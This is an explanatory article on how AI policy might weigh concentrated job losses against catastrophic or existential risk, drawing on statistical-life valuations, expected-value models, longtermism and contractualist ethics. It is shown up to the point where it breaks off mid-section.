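# How AI governance should weigh local economic harm against catastrophic risk

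## What is being weighed, and for whom

Governments and companies that make rules for artificial intelligence (AI) have to consider two kinds of harm. Local economic harm is the loss of jobs, income or livelihood concentrated among particular workers, trades or places. Catastrophic risk is a chance of sudden harm on a very large scale, such as mass death. Existential risk is the extreme case, a chance of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's prospects. Weighing livelihoods against catastrophe is partly an empirical question about how likely each harm is and how long it lasts. The decision also depends on moral questions about whether a small chance of death for everyone can outweigh a certain loss for a few, and whether the people who would bear a loss should have more say in it.

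Both harms were debated in the United States throughout the autumn of 2026. On 8 September Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and wrote that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans*, reported that Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment science, agreed with him and put the chance above 10 percent within the next decade. The same month Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced plans for a bill that would permanently ban superintelligent AI and pause advanced AI research until the country had a new safety regime.

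Others thought the alarm was distracting people from more ordinary problems. Albergotti (2026), in *We have nothing to fear but AI fear itself*, argued that people who believe the warnings blindly will miss the risk of economic and social upheaval. Leigh Phillips, in Jacobin's *AI Hype Is Real. So Is AI Risk* (2026), described a similar suspicion across much of the American left and then argued against it. Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, took a middle position, telling Mills (2026), in *AI doomsday hype is "stealing all the attention" from immediate threats*, that of course people should worry about the apocalypse, but that AI was going to affect jobs and needed a policy response. Jobs were still getting some attention in Congress, where Senator Ron Wyden introduced a bill in October to double unemployment benefits to 52 weeks if the jobless rate jumps, according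 to CBS News' *As AI layoff fears mount, lawmakers weigh a bigger safety net*.

### Two harms, six features

The two harms differ in at least six ways that might matter to a decision.

| Feature | Local economic harm | Catastrophic risk |
|---|---|---|
| Loss per person | Income, for months or years | Life |
| Number of people | Thousands to millions | Millions, up to everyone alive |
| Probability | High for some trades; certain for people already laid off | Disputed by orders of magnitude |
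| Concentration | Particular trades, employers and towns | A whole population |
| Reversibility | Often partial | None for the dead |
| Whether money can make it good | Mostly, for lost wages | No, for the dead |

Four of the rows make catastrophe look like the more serious concern. Probability and concentration count in the workers' favor, and much of the moral argument is about how much weight those two features should get.

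Probability means something different for job losses than for extinction. Statisticians can count layoffs after they happen, although forecasters disagree beforehand, even about the direction of AI's effect on jobs. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) traced this disagreement to two disputes, one about how fast AI will improve and firms will adopt it, and the other about how quickly it will create new jobs. There is no comparable record for extinction. VandeHei and Allen took the insiders' warnings seriously but still called them "impossible to validate or appraise".

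Concentration is connected to the last row of the table. When a loss falls on one town, the rest of the country can pay for it, but a catastrophe that reaches everybody leaves no one outside it to compensate the victims. Still, a displaced worker whom nobody compensates is no better off because the country could have afforded to do so. The entry for lost wages therefore depends on policy, and Wyden's bill, for instance, would change it.

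Size alone does not distinguish local economic harm from catastrophic risk. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts to rate 24 AI risks over several anonymous rounds, in which they could read one another's reasons and revise their ratings. The experts rated inequality and unemployment on the same five-point scale as weapons and cyberattacks. The top rating, "catastrophic", meant for example more than 1 million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial loss. If a million workers lost $100,000 each, their losses would reach the financial threshold without any deaths. The definition of catastrophic risk above therefore depends on suddenness and on harms like mass death, not just on a sum of money.

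### Three conflicts in one argument

The autumn dispute involved three conflicts, and participants were often arguing about different ones. Someone can side with the workers in one without siding with them in the others.

Money and regulatory attention are limited, so effort spent on one harm is unavailable for the other. Mollick's complaint is about this trade-off, as is the disagreement between two commentaries from the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank. *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them*, from 2025, recommended that policymakers, with resources shrinking, spend most of their time on risks more urgent than extinction. *Congress must pass a new federal law on AI governance* would limit federal standards, at least at first, to cybersecurity, biological risks and loss of control over AI systems, which leaves out job losses. Where scarcity is the only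 problem, the two harms are connected only by the shared budget, and a large enough budget would end the conflict.

A bigger budget does not help in the same way when the safety measure itself eliminates jobs or slows growth. A pause on advanced research would take income from people who build and supply the industry, and it would delay any growth the technology would have brought. Mills Rodrigo (2026), in *Why Isn't American Labor Leading the Fight Against AI?*, found that many unions see reasons to back the industry despite the predicted job losses. It may also matter morally who causes a job loss. The government would be directly responsible for jobs lost to a pause, whereas if an employer automates a job, the government has at most failed to help the worker. Some moral theories treat these cases alike and others do not. The conflict could also disappear, because a pause that kept dangerous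 systems off the market would presumably delay the layoffs those systems would have caused.

Some objections concern who should make the decisions. Wimbish and Dayen (2026), in *Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI*, called the mood "mass panic" and objected to the largest AI firms coordinating a slowdown among themselves, which they regarded as forming a cartel. Perriello (2026), writing from the campaign trail in *To Wary Working People, AI Preemption Is the New Nafta*, compared preemption, meaning federal law that overrides the states' own rules on AI, to the North American trade agreement of the 1990s, which many American factory workers blame for the loss of their jobs. Neither objection depends on which harm is worse, since someone could think extinction by far the graver danger and still deny that AI companies, or Congress overriding the states, should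 set the pace.

### Weight and say

That last conflict is easier to follow if we distinguish a person's weight, which is how much their interests count in judging the outcome, from their say, which is how much power they have over the decision. A five-year-old who lives beside a reactor has full weight in a decision about its safety but no say in it. An inspector who lives three hundred miles away has a great deal of say, though perhaps nothing at stake.

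A stakeholder is anyone whose interests a decision affects, whether or not they take part in it. Displaced workers are therefore stakeholders in AI policy, and so are the shareholders of AI companies. If the catastrophe in question would kill everyone, then everyone is a stakeholder, so the term does little to help decide between people's interests. A more useful concept is a claim, which is a person's moral reason to have a decision go one way because of what it does to them. Unlike stakeholder status, claims vary in strength, and much of the philosophical disagreement is about what makes a claim strong and whether many weak claims can together outweigh a strong one.

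The experts whom Saeri and colleagues surveyed saw a gap between the people exposed to AI's harms and those in a position to prevent them. For nearly all of the 24 risks, they rated the vulnerability of AI users and "affected stakeholders" (the public, consumers and employees subject to AI decisions) at 4 or 5 out of 5. They mostly rated affected stakeholders' responsibility at 2 or 3, but gave developers of general-purpose AI and public regulators 4 or 5. One participant wrote that affected people "lack both the agency and systemic leverage" to reduce the risks. This is close to the gap between the weight people's interests receive and the say they have, but the study's measure of responsibility combined obligation, capability and causal influence. A company may well have a duty to reduce a danger it creates without having any right to decide how much of that danger other people should accept.

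Expected harm is the size of a harm multiplied by its probability. A 1 in 100 chance of an accident that would kill 200 people has an expected harm of two deaths, the same as an accident that is certain to kill two. Saeri and colleagues cite ISO 31000, an international standard for risk management, as advising organisations to allocate effort in proportion to expected harm. Much of the disagreement between the positions is about whether that rule is right when one of the harms is the death of a whole population.

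### Programme J and Programme C

An invented case lets readers compare the positions on the same facts. A country of 300 million people can fund one of two programmes that cost the same.

- Programme J, for jobs, spares 100,000 displaced workers a certain loss of $100,000 each.
- Programme C, for catastrophe, cuts the chance of a catastrophe that would kill all 300 million inhabitants from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2,000.

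These numbers are illustrative, not estimates. A starting risk of 1 in 1,000 is far below Hubinger's figure and falls within the range of 0.01 to 0.35 percent by 2030 that Saeri and colleagues report from forecasting tournaments. Some of those tournaments used a much stricter definition of catastrophe.

The case simplifies reality in ways that matter later. The workers' loss is certain, whereas real forecasts of displacement are not, and the probability of catastrophe is given without a margin of error. The rest of humanity survives, so the risk is catastrophic but not existential. The two programmes compete only for limited money, since neither puts anyone out of work. The case does not specify who chooses between them. The 100,000 workers are also among the 300 million, so each has a claim to both programmes.

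### The price of a statistical life

Programme J prevents a loss of money and Programme C reduces a risk of death, so comparing them in a single unit requires an exchange rate. The example uses $13 million for each death avoided. This figure is a value of a statistical life, the sum a government uses to price small reductions in the risk of death.

The US Environmental Protection Agency's *Mortality Risk Valuation* illustrates the value of a statistical life with an example. Suppose 100,000 people would pay an average of $100 each to lower their own risk of dying in the next year by 1 in 100,000. On average, one fewer person in the group would die that year. The group would pay $10 million in total for that reduction, and this is the value of a statistical life. Nobody in the group has named a price for a particular person's life, and the agency states that the figure is not what anyone would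 pay to prevent a certain death.

Thirteen million dollars is close to the value of a statistical life that US agencies now use. The Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) currently gives $14.2 million for analyses with a base year of 2025. The Department of Health and Human Services uses a central estimate of $14.1 million in 2025 dollars (Kearsley, *HHS Standard Values for Regulatory Analysis, 2026*, 2026). EPA (2024) recommends $10.7 million in 2022 dollars, or roughly $12 million in 2025 dollars.

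EPA's number looks a little more precise than it is. It is the average of a curve fitted to 26 estimates published between 1974 and 1991, which run from $1.34 million to $30.23 million. For most of them, economists inferred the value from the extra pay workers get for riskier jobs. The agency describes the studies as dated.

It is also unclear how well such a number fits Programme C, because all the deaths would come at once. EPA lists the difference between ordinary and catastrophic risks among eight dimensions that affect how people perceive danger, and it warns that applying a value from one category to another may introduce bias. For most of the eight, it finds too little evidence to support a numerical correction. A roofer who accepts higher pay for dangerous work presumably expects his family to outlive him if he falls, so an economist can infer little from his wage about what he would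 pay to prevent a disaster that would kill them too. The size of each person's risk is not a problem, since Programme C lowers it by 1 in 2,000 and EPA describes its rules as typically bringing reductions of up to 1 in 1,000 a year.

Measuring the other side of the comparison in dollars is also a problem, because a benefit-cost test adds up gains and losses regardless of who has them, as EPA acknowledges. A $100,000 loss counts the same for a laid-off machinist as for an investor.

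Pricing both harms in dollars is disputed. The Center for Progressive Reform, an advocacy group that favours stronger regulation, objects that the value of a statistical life has "deep and controversial value judgments" built into it. Critics on the other side say agencies set the number too high. In February 2026 the Consumer Product Safety Commission (2026) withdrew its 2024 guidance on the subject, citing among other faults "the appearance of improperly inflating benefits".

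When a regulator declines to put a dollar value on a harm, an analysis that adds up dollars counts that harm as zero. In January 2026, for example, EPA announced that it would stop putting dollar values on certain health effects of ozone and fine particles because the values were too uncertain, according to The Regulatory Review's *Valuing and Devaluing Regulatory Benefits* (2026).

The expert survey shows that an implied price for a death can be far from official values when nobody sets out to choose it. The survey's threshold for catastrophe was 1 million deaths or $100 billion. Treating those as equivalent values each death at $100,000, which is less than a hundredth of the official US values and the same amount one worker loses in the example. Saeri and colleagues did not intend the threshold as an exchange rate, and they caution that the thresholds for different kinds of harm may not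 be equivalent.

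## The case for counting total expected harm

The simplest way to weigh lost livelihoods against a chance of catastrophe is to estimate the total expected harm of each to everyone affected, and address the larger one first. On this view, equal interests count equally, whether the people at risk are neighbours or strangers, and whether or not anyone can name them in advance. A death outweighs a layoff only because dying is worse for a person than losing a job. Catastrophe gets no special priority, so job losses would come first if their expected harm were larger.

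The number of people at risk clearly matters in easy cases. If an official can protect either a town of 1,000 or a town of 10,000 from the same flood, the official will find it hard to justify to the larger town a decision to protect the smaller one. Probabilities matter too. A government makes thousands of small safety decisions, and if it always buys the largest expected reduction in deaths, it will almost certainly end up with fewer deaths than it would under another rule on the same budget. That argument is weaker for a catastrophe that can happen only once, because luck can't average out over many decisions.

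### Working the example

Programme C cuts each inhabitant's risk of death by 1 in 2,000. At $13 million per statistical life, that cut is worth $6,500 per person, or $1.95 trillion for the whole country, which is 195 times the $10 billion in losses that Programme J prevents.

The margin is so large that C would still have the larger total if it cut the risk by anything more than about 1 in 390,000, or if a statistical life were worth only $70,000. Even if C had just a 1 percent chance of working, its expected value would be $19.5 billion, nearly twice that of J.

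On this view, dollars matter only as a measure of how well people's lives go. Laid-off workers need money more than most people do, so a consistent defender of the view should give their dollars extra weight. Counting each of those dollars ten times raises J to $100 billion, which is still about a twentieth of C.

The weak point is that the example assumes how much C reduces the risk. A real regulator would have to estimate the reduction, and a 195-fold error is possible where experts disagree by orders of magnitude about the starting risk.

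### What the living have at stake

None of this arithmetic involves future generations. Shulman and Thornley argued in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* that the same is true of real policy in the United States. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people. For the next hundred years, they use the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates of a 10 percent chance of an existential catastrophe from AI, a 3 percent chance of one from engineered pandemics and a 5 percent chance of full-scale nuclear war. Together these give at least a 17 percent chance of global catastrophe in a century, or about 1.85 percent in a decade if the risk is constant. An American alive today would then have about a 1 percent chance of dying in such a catastrophe within ten years, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

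Shulman and Thornley estimate that a package of measures, including prototype vaccines, monitoring of wastewater for new pathogens, nuclear arms agreements and research on AI safety, would cost less than $400 billion over ten years. They judge that it would cut the chance of a global catastrophe, which would kill at least five in nine people, by at least 0.1 percentage points. Each American's risk of dying in one would therefore fall by about 0.055 points, which across 330 million people means 181,500 lives saved in expectation. At $7 million a life, the bottom of the Department of Transportation's range for 2021, the benefit is $1.27 trillion. If all of it arrives at the end of the decade, discounting at 7 percent a year reduces it to $646 billion. About 80 percent of the years of life saved would go to Americans already alive, and their share alone, $517 billion, exceeds the cost.

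Most of these assumptions are cautious. With less cautious ones (a 0.5-point reduction, a value of $11.8 million per life and a 3 percent discount rate), the benefits come to more than 20 times the cost. But the size of the risk reduction is a judgment. Shulman and Thornley defend it by imagining a large set of worlds that fit the evidence about ours and claiming that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least 1 in 1,000 of them. On their cautious figures, the package costs more than its benefits are worth if the true reduction is below about 0.06 points. AI also accounts for only $10 billion of the roughly $320 billion they itemise, so the total mainly supports spending on pandemics.

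In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2025) reached a much larger figure for AI alone. He began with the Covid-19 pandemic, when the United States gave up about 4 percent of GDP when facing a mortality risk of about 0.3 percent. If a life is valued at $10 million, avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year's GDP per head.

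In his model, a single representative person divides income between consumption and reducing a one-time risk of extinction. At the best division, the ratio of safety spending to consumption equals the product of three numbers:

- the percentage fall in extinction risk from spending 1 percent more on safety;
- the extinction risk itself;
- the value of the person's remaining life, in years of consumption.

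Jones's rough lower values are 0.01, 1 percent and 180, which multiply to 1.8 percent. His full baseline assumes a 1 percent risk, of which spending could remove at most half, and assumes that spending a whole year's GDP would achieve half of that maximum reduction. Under these assumptions, optimal spending is 15.8 percent of GDP every year for a decade. If the starting risk is 0.5 percent, optimal spending falls to 8.3 percent. When he drew the uncertain inputs at random from wide ranges, the average optimum was still above 8 percent, although spending nothing was best in some cases where the risk was low and the spending ineffective.

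Shulman and Thornley's package would cost around 0.14 percent of GDP a year, and Jones's baseline is about a hundred times as large. They differ partly because Shulman and Thornley priced particular measures, whereas Jones assumed a relationship between spending and safety, which nobody has measured, and calculated the best amount to spend. Jones's model also has only one representative person, so it cannot distinguish local economic harm, such as the closure of one town's main employer, from a small sacrifice by everyone.

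### How fast extra income loses value

Safety can also reduce growth, a tradeoff Jones examined in an earlier paper, *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023). He supposed that advanced AI would raise consumption by 10 percent a year, and that each year of using it would carry a 1 percent chance of killing everyone. He calls his risk figures "completely made up". He then asks how many years to run the technology.

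A year of life is worth about $250,000 to an average American, around six times annual consumption of $40,000. A 1 percent chance of losing it is an expected loss of 6 percent of a year's consumption. Another year of AI brings a 10 percent gain, so the risk is worth taking. As people get richer, a year of life becomes worth more relative to consumption. The best time to stop is when it is worth ten times consumption, because the expected loss then equals the 10 percent gain. In Jones's notation, the rule is v(c) = g/δ, where v(c) is the value of a year of life in years of consumption, g is the growth rate and δ is the yearly risk. If the yearly risk is 2 percent, the expected loss is 12 percent from the outset, which exceeds the gain, so the best choice is never to start.

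The time it takes to reach the stopping point depends on how quickly extra income loses value, which economists describe with the parameter γ (gamma). When γ is 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to wellbeing. When γ is 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before. Jones's results for a yearly risk of 1 percent depend heavily on which value is used.

| γ | Years of AI-driven growth | Final consumption | Total chance of extinction |
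|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 times today's | 33 percent |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 times today's | 4 percent |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 times today's | 2 percent |

With γ at 1, a society that maximises expected wellbeing should accept a 1 in 3 chance of human extinction in order to become 55 times richer. With γ at 2, the benefit of extra consumption is capped. If being dead counts as 0, an average American's life today is worth 6 in Jones's calibration, and no amount of consumption could raise it above 7, so unlimited wealth would justify at most a 1 in 7 chance of extinction.

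Jones found that if AI also brought large cuts in mortality, even people with a high γ could reasonably accept a large existential risk, because they would be trading one risk of death for another and the declining value of money would not matter. In an online extension of the model, *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’*, however, allowing for some economic growth without advanced AI weakens the case for accepting high levels of risk.

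A high γ makes a rich society cautious about gambling for growth, and it also gives more weight to losses among the poor, including displaced workers. With γ at 2, a dollar does four times as much good for someone on half the average income as for someone on the average income. But Jones points out that poor people would be more willing to gamble, since they have more to gain from higher consumption.

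### Adding people not yet born

If Programme C's catastrophe would end the species and not just one country, the total could also include everyone who would otherwise have lived later. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave an estimate he considered conservative, in which Earth supports a billion people at a time for another billion years. At a hundred years per life, that makes ten quadrillion lives (10^16). Bostrom concluded that cutting existential risk by a millionth of one percentage point would be worth at least as much as saving a hundred million lives, as Thorstad (2023) recounts in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*.

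On Bostrom's count, a version of Programme C that halved a 1 in 1,000 chance of extinction would save five trillion lives in expectation, compared with 150,000 in the original case. Programme J's $10 billion is equivalent to about 770 statistical lives, so any reduction in extinction risk greater than 1 in 13 trillion would outweigh it.

Hilary Greaves and Will MacAskill defend a general thesis of this kind, strong longtermism. Mogensen (2022), in *Respect for others' risk attitudes and the long-run future*, summarises it as the view that effects on the far future matter most in determining how good our options are. Greaves and MacAskill estimated that early efforts to detect dangerous asteroids cost fourteen cents per expected life saved. The best-known argument for the thesis has three premises: the expected future population is enormous, future lives will be good on average, and a future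 with more good lives in it is better, other things equal. The last premise is the most controversial, since many people think it is important to make people happy without thinking it is important to create more happy people.

Ordinary cost-benefit analysis discounts future benefits, which shrinks these totals. The lower of the two rates that Shulman and Thornley report for the Environmental Protection Agency is 2 percent a year, at which a benefit 500 years away counts about one twenty-thousandth as much as the same benefit today. The usual reasons for discounting are that money invested now would grow and that people are impatient. Longtermists can accept both as facts about money and still deny that someone born in 2526 matters less than someone alive today.

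Shulman and Thornley object that a government following the longtermist argument would demand extreme sacrifices from living people for tiny reductions in existential risk. It might, for example, cut Social Security and medical care to pay for sealed colonies of people trained to restart civilisation. They think no democracy would keep such a policy for long, and that spending guided by what living citizens would pay for their own safety would reduce existential risk by almost as much. A committed longtermist could accept this as political advice and still believe that the larger total is correct.

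### Vanishingly small probabilities

Once ten quadrillion lives are at stake, almost any proposal that claims to reduce extinction risk can outweigh almost any ordinary good. Suppose a laboratory offers to lower the risk by 1 in a trillion for the price of Programme J. That reduction would save 10,000 lives in expectation, so the laboratory would have a better claim to the money than 100,000 displaced workers, even though no conceivable evidence could distinguish its offer from an empty promise. Philosophers call it fanaticism to follow expected-value reasoning this far.

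Fanaticism is not a problem for the original Programme C, because governments routinely regulate smaller risks than the one it removes. Hardly anyone considers seat belt laws fanatical, although only about 1 in 8,000 Americans dies on the roads each year.

A defender of totals could also ignore probabilities below some cutoff, but then the answer depends on how someone divides the decisions. A thousand measures that each cut the risk by 1 in 2 million would fall below a cutoff of 1 in a million, yet together they achieve as much as Programme C.

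Another way to depart from simple expected values is to give extra weight to the worst outcomes. The philosopher Lara Buchak defends a theory that permits this, and she argues that decisions mainly affecting future people should be very cautious in this sense. Richard Pettigrew showed that, with apparently reasonable numbers, this caution can make extinction the better choice, because the long future could contain terrible suffering. Mogensen rejects the argument for this conclusion. Buchak's case for caution rests on respecting the risk attitudes of the people a decision affects, and he argues that nobody has found an acceptable way to combine those attitudes when the decision also changes who will exist.

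### Thorstad's corrections

Thorstad accepts, for the sake of argument, that totals are what matter. His claim is that longtermists have calculated them wrongly, in three ways.

Bostrom's millionth of a percentage point is a reduction in risk over the whole billion years. For humanity to have even a 1 in 100 million chance of lasting that long, the risk in each century has to be below about two in a million. Many longtermists put this century's risk at 15 to 20 percent. Even this tiny reduction therefore requires the risk per century to fall about a hundred-thousandfold and stay there for ten million centuries, nearly all of them beyond the control of anyone now alive.

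Longtermists also tend to ignore the other dangers that would remain after removing one. If humanity faces a 20 percent chance of extinction every century, its expected future is only about four more centuries, so preventing one disaster adds far less than a million years. Thorstad applied this correction to Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie's study of a $250 billion biosecurity programme that would cut biological extinction risk by 1 percent. In one of their models, the programme cost between $31 and $1,600 per year of life saved. With a total risk of 20 percent a century, the range rises to between $12,500 and $625,000, or to between $60,000 and $3.1 million if the programme lowers the risk only in the present century. The best global health charities save a year of life for about $100. When Thorstad set the total risk at 1 percent a century and kept the programme's effect permanent,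 the original range hardly changed. Longtermists who are more pessimistic about the world's other dangers should therefore put a lower value on removing any one of them.

His last correction is to the assumption, made in many estimates, that the population will stay in the billions for as long as humanity survives. Under standard demographic models, there is a significant chance that it will fall well below one billion.

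The usual reply is that the present is an unusually dangerous period and that risk will soon fall to a permanently low level. If so, getting through this century would secure a very long future, and the total expected harm from a catastrophe now would again be very large. Thorstad mostly sets this hypothesis aside. It is hard to accept without evidence, because it requires confidence about safety many thousands of years from now.

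Even without it, counting future people raises the stakes of extinction roughly twelvefold, far less than the millionfold increase that Bostrom's count implies. A population of ten billion lasting four more centuries would live about 4 trillion years in total, while the 8 billion people alive now have perhaps 320 billion years left, at 40 years each. Thorstad's corrections don't affect the original Programme C, where all 150,000 expected deaths are of people already alive.

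### Who bears the loss

Mogensen illustrates the trouble with ignoring who loses by imagining two people who each have a wellbeing of 5. Tossing a coin would instead give one of them 11 and the other 0. The total rises from 10 to 11 however the coin lands, so anyone who cares only about totals should toss it. But the toss is certain to leave one person with nothing, and if both are cautious enough about risk, both would rather keep what they have.

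Choosing C over J has a similar feature, because the country gains $1.95 trillion while 100,000 workers go without $100,000 each. A defender of totals can answer that the gains are large enough to compensate those workers. A tax of about $33 on each inhabitant would cover their losses in full and leave nearly all of each inhabitant's $6,500 benefit. That is a good argument for funding C and compensating the workers. It is less reassuring if the government never passes the tax, since the total favours C either way. Some philosophers go further and deny that any number of small benefits can outweigh one person's large loss.

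### Accepting extinction for a larger total

Jones's 1 in 3 gamble shows that adding up expected benefits does not always favour safety. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, makes a more alarming version of the point in AI Frontiers' *Suicidal Compassion* (2026). He criticises total utilitarianism, the theory that the right action produces the greatest sum of wellbeing across all sentient beings. If AIs can be sentient, and can turn energy into happiness more efficiently than people can, the largest sum might come from giving them nearly everything. Suppose a universe of happy AIs would contain 1,000 times as much wellbeing as a future with humans alone. A total utilitarian should then prefer a gamble with a 99.8 percent chance of destroying everyone, humans and AIs alike, to the certain survival of humanity, because a 0.2 percent chance of that universe offers twice as much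 expected wellbeing.

Hendrycks thinks the danger is practical because many influential people at AI companies lean towards this theory. He imagines that the public votes to keep humans in control, and that utilitarian staff might defy the vote by releasing AIs they expect to govern better. His evidence that anyone would do this is thin. It includes marriages and a shared house linking Anthropic's staff to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible. He also cites one researcher's estimate that about 10 percent of AI professionals are comfortable with human extinction because they think AI will be morally superior. He acknowledges that perhaps none of the people he names endorse extinction. In November, Williams (2026) made the related charge in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It* that the movement is too close to AI companies and too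 open to handing over the future.

In *Utilitarianism / Extinction / EA’s*, an online discussion among effective altruists, the opening post recommended the essay, but several commenters objected. One said that effective altruists are almost obsessively concerned about extinction, and that a utilitarian can want humans to stay in control because AIs might feel nothing or might suffer. Another pointed out that an AI with the wrong goals would have no reason to maximise anybody's wellbeing, so even someone who wanted a universe of happy AIs would first have to make AI safe. These are good reasons for a utilitarian to be careful now, but they would weaken if researchers became confident that AIs were happy and well-intentioned.

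A commenter also complained that Hendrycks rejects impartiality because he dislikes its conclusions, and that slave owners could have rejected it for the same reason. His alternative, Eigenism, gives more weight to the wellbeing of people who are more closely connected to the decision-maker. The blog post *Dan Hendrycks' Moral Theory Is Very Implausible*, published before his essay, notes that under his illustrative figures, a person matters about 360 billion times more to themselves than a foreign stranger does. A government that used weights like these could hardly claim to treat its citizens equally.

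Governments could avoid Hendrycks's gamble by counting only human interests, as Shulman and Thornley's cost-benefit test in effect does. They would still face Jones's gambles, in which every benefit goes to humans.

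## The case for comparing what each person stands to lose

Programme C has the larger total because 300 million people each gain $6,500. Nobody gains more than that, while each worker who goes without Programme J loses about 15 times as much. Some philosophers think this comparison between individuals should decide which programme the government chooses. On their view, a government must be able to justify its choice to each person separately, and it may not be enough to tell someone who lost a great deal that many others each gained a little.

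The best-known theory of this kind is T. M. Scanlon's contractualism, which holds that an act is right if no individual could reasonably reject a principle permitting it. Because people can object only on their own behalf, the natural way to apply the test is to compare claims two at a time and satisfy the strongest. *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk* (Steuwer 2021) retells one of Scanlon's examples. Jones has had an accident in a television transmitter room and is suffering extremely painful electric shocks. Rescuing him would interrupt the broadcast of a World Cup match for fifteen minutes and upset millions of viewers. It seems obvious that someone should rescue him, even though the viewers' annoyance might add up to more than his pain.

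Curran (2025), in *Longtermism and aggregation*, gives a similar case in which a life is at stake. A bystander can save an unconscious man lying on a railway track by stopping the approaching train, but this will make all the passengers somewhat late. Curran thinks the bystander must stop the train no matter how many people are on board. She sets aside knock-on effects, such as a passenger missing urgent medical care.

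Philosophers who reject aggregation (adding up different people's claims so that many small ones can outweigh a large one) often appeal to the separateness of persons. If a thousand train passengers each lose ten minutes, no single person loses a week, and nobody suffers anything worse than being late. Frances Kamm adds that weighing their lateness against a man's life disrespects him.

Chappell (2025), in *Only Aggregationists Respect the Separateness of Persons*, argues that the first argument's premise supports adding up harms. If separate people have independent value, then torturing five people to death is five times as bad as torturing one, and only views that add up harms can account for this. This is a good objection to ignoring numbers when the harms are equal, but it is less persuasive as a reason to run over the man on the track.

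A critic of aggregation can accept the arithmetic of total harm. Curran allows that, with enough passengers, letting the man die might produce the better outcome, but she denies that this would make letting him die permissible.

### Voorhoeve's rule

Refusing to add claims at all leads to hard cases too. If only the strongest claim matters, it is better to stop one person from breaking both legs than to stop a million people from each breaking one, as Francis (2024), in *Aggregating Small Risks of Serious Harms*, points out. Many philosophers therefore want a rule that adds up broken legs but not late trains. The most popular is the one that Voorhoeve (2014), in *How should we aggregate competing claims?*, proposed. It has five steps:

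1. Everyone whose wellbeing is at stake has a claim.
2. Claims compete when it is impossible to satisfy them all.
3. A claim is stronger the more the person would gain from help, and the worse off they would be without it.
4. A claim is relevant only if it is strong enough relative to the strongest competing claim.
5. The right choice is the one that satisfies the greatest sum of relevant claims, weighted by their strength.

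The argument depends mostly on step 4, which needs a definition of "strong enough". *Why One Should Count only Claims with which One Can Sympathize* (Voorhoeve, 2015) bases a definition on how far people may favour themselves over others. Someone about to become paraplegic may use their own money to prevent it, even if the same money would save a stranger's life. Paraplegia is therefore relevant to death, and preventing enough cases of it can take priority over saving one person's life. Nobody may let a stranger die to avoid a headache, so headaches are irrelevant to death and no number of them can outweigh it.

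Voorhoeve reports an online survey that put both choices to 532 people, mainly philosophy students in London and members of a philosophy mailing list. About 64 percent gave answers that fit his rule. Another 31 percent would save the one life in both cases, and 4 percent thought that enough headaches could also outweigh a death. He cautions that the sample probably overrepresented people already interested in the question.

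The rule can produce circular choices. Suppose that mild impairments are relevant to severe ones, and severe ones to death, but mild ones are not relevant to death. A government might then have to prevent ten severe impairments rather than one death, a hundred mild impairments rather than the ten severe ones, and one death rather than the hundred mild impairments. Privitera (2017), in *Aggregate Relevant Claims in Rescue Cases?*, argues that Voorhoeve fails to solve the problems this causes. Tomlin (2017), in *On limited aggregation*, is less troubled by the circle, because what someone ought to choose can depend on the alternatives.

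Tomlin raises a different objection, about groups whose members have claims of different strengths. Suppose the rule favours saving ten people from severe impairment over saving one from death. Now add the same number of people with mild impairments to each side. If a claim has to be relevant to the strongest claim it competes with, the people added to the dying person's side count, because they compete with severe impairments, but those added to the other side don't, because they compete with a death. Adding enough people would therefore flip the decision in favour of the dying person's side, even though both sides gained the same claims. Measuring every claim against the strongest one on either side avoids this result, but Tomlin finds that reading counterintuitive too. Real policies nearly always affect people to different degrees, so a government using the rule would have to choose a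 reading.

### Claims under risk

Voorhoeve states his rule for choices whose outcomes are certain. To apply it to a risk, someone has to decide how strong a person's claim is when the harm may never happen.

*Longtermism, aggregation, and catastrophic risk* (Curran, 2022) illustrates the two main answers with a case about five doses of medicine. Bernard has a deadly disease and needs all five doses to survive. Five other people are healthy, but exactly one of them will develop the disease, and nobody knows which. Giving each of them one dose would protect all five.

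On an ex ante view, the strength of a person's claim depends on their prospects before the outcome is known. Bernard will almost certainly die without the medicine, while each of the others has a 1 in 5 chance of dying, so Bernard's claim is five times as strong. On an ex post view, the strength of claims depends on the pattern of losses that would result. One person dies whoever gets the medicine, so there is one claim against death on each side and the two are equally strong.

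If there were a 60 percent chance that one of the five would fall ill, the ex post claim on their side would have 60 percent of its full strength. If each of the five instead had an independent 1 in 5 risk, there would be several ex post claims, because more than one of them might die. The first would have about 67 percent of full strength, which is the chance of at least one death, and the second about 26 percent, the chance of at least two.

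Johann Frick defends the ex ante view with a case about vaccines, which *On Ex Ante Contractualism* (Rüger 2018) explains and criticises. A virus will kill a million children unless they receive one of two vaccines. The first saves every child but leaves each with a paralysed leg. The second gives each child a 99.9 percent chance of surviving unharmed and a 0.1 percent chance of dying. Any parent who cared only about their own child would choose the second. An ex post view favours the first, because about a thousand children will probably die if the second is used. Frick thinks this is a mistake, because the second vaccine is in each child's interest at the time of the decision.

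### Ten patients or 100 million people

In Curran's main case, a philanthropist named Arthur can pay for treatment that will almost certainly save the lives of ten patients, or he can fund AI security research. The research would halve the risk of a catastrophe in a country of 100 million people, from 1 in a million to 1 in 2 million, which would save 50 lives in expectation.

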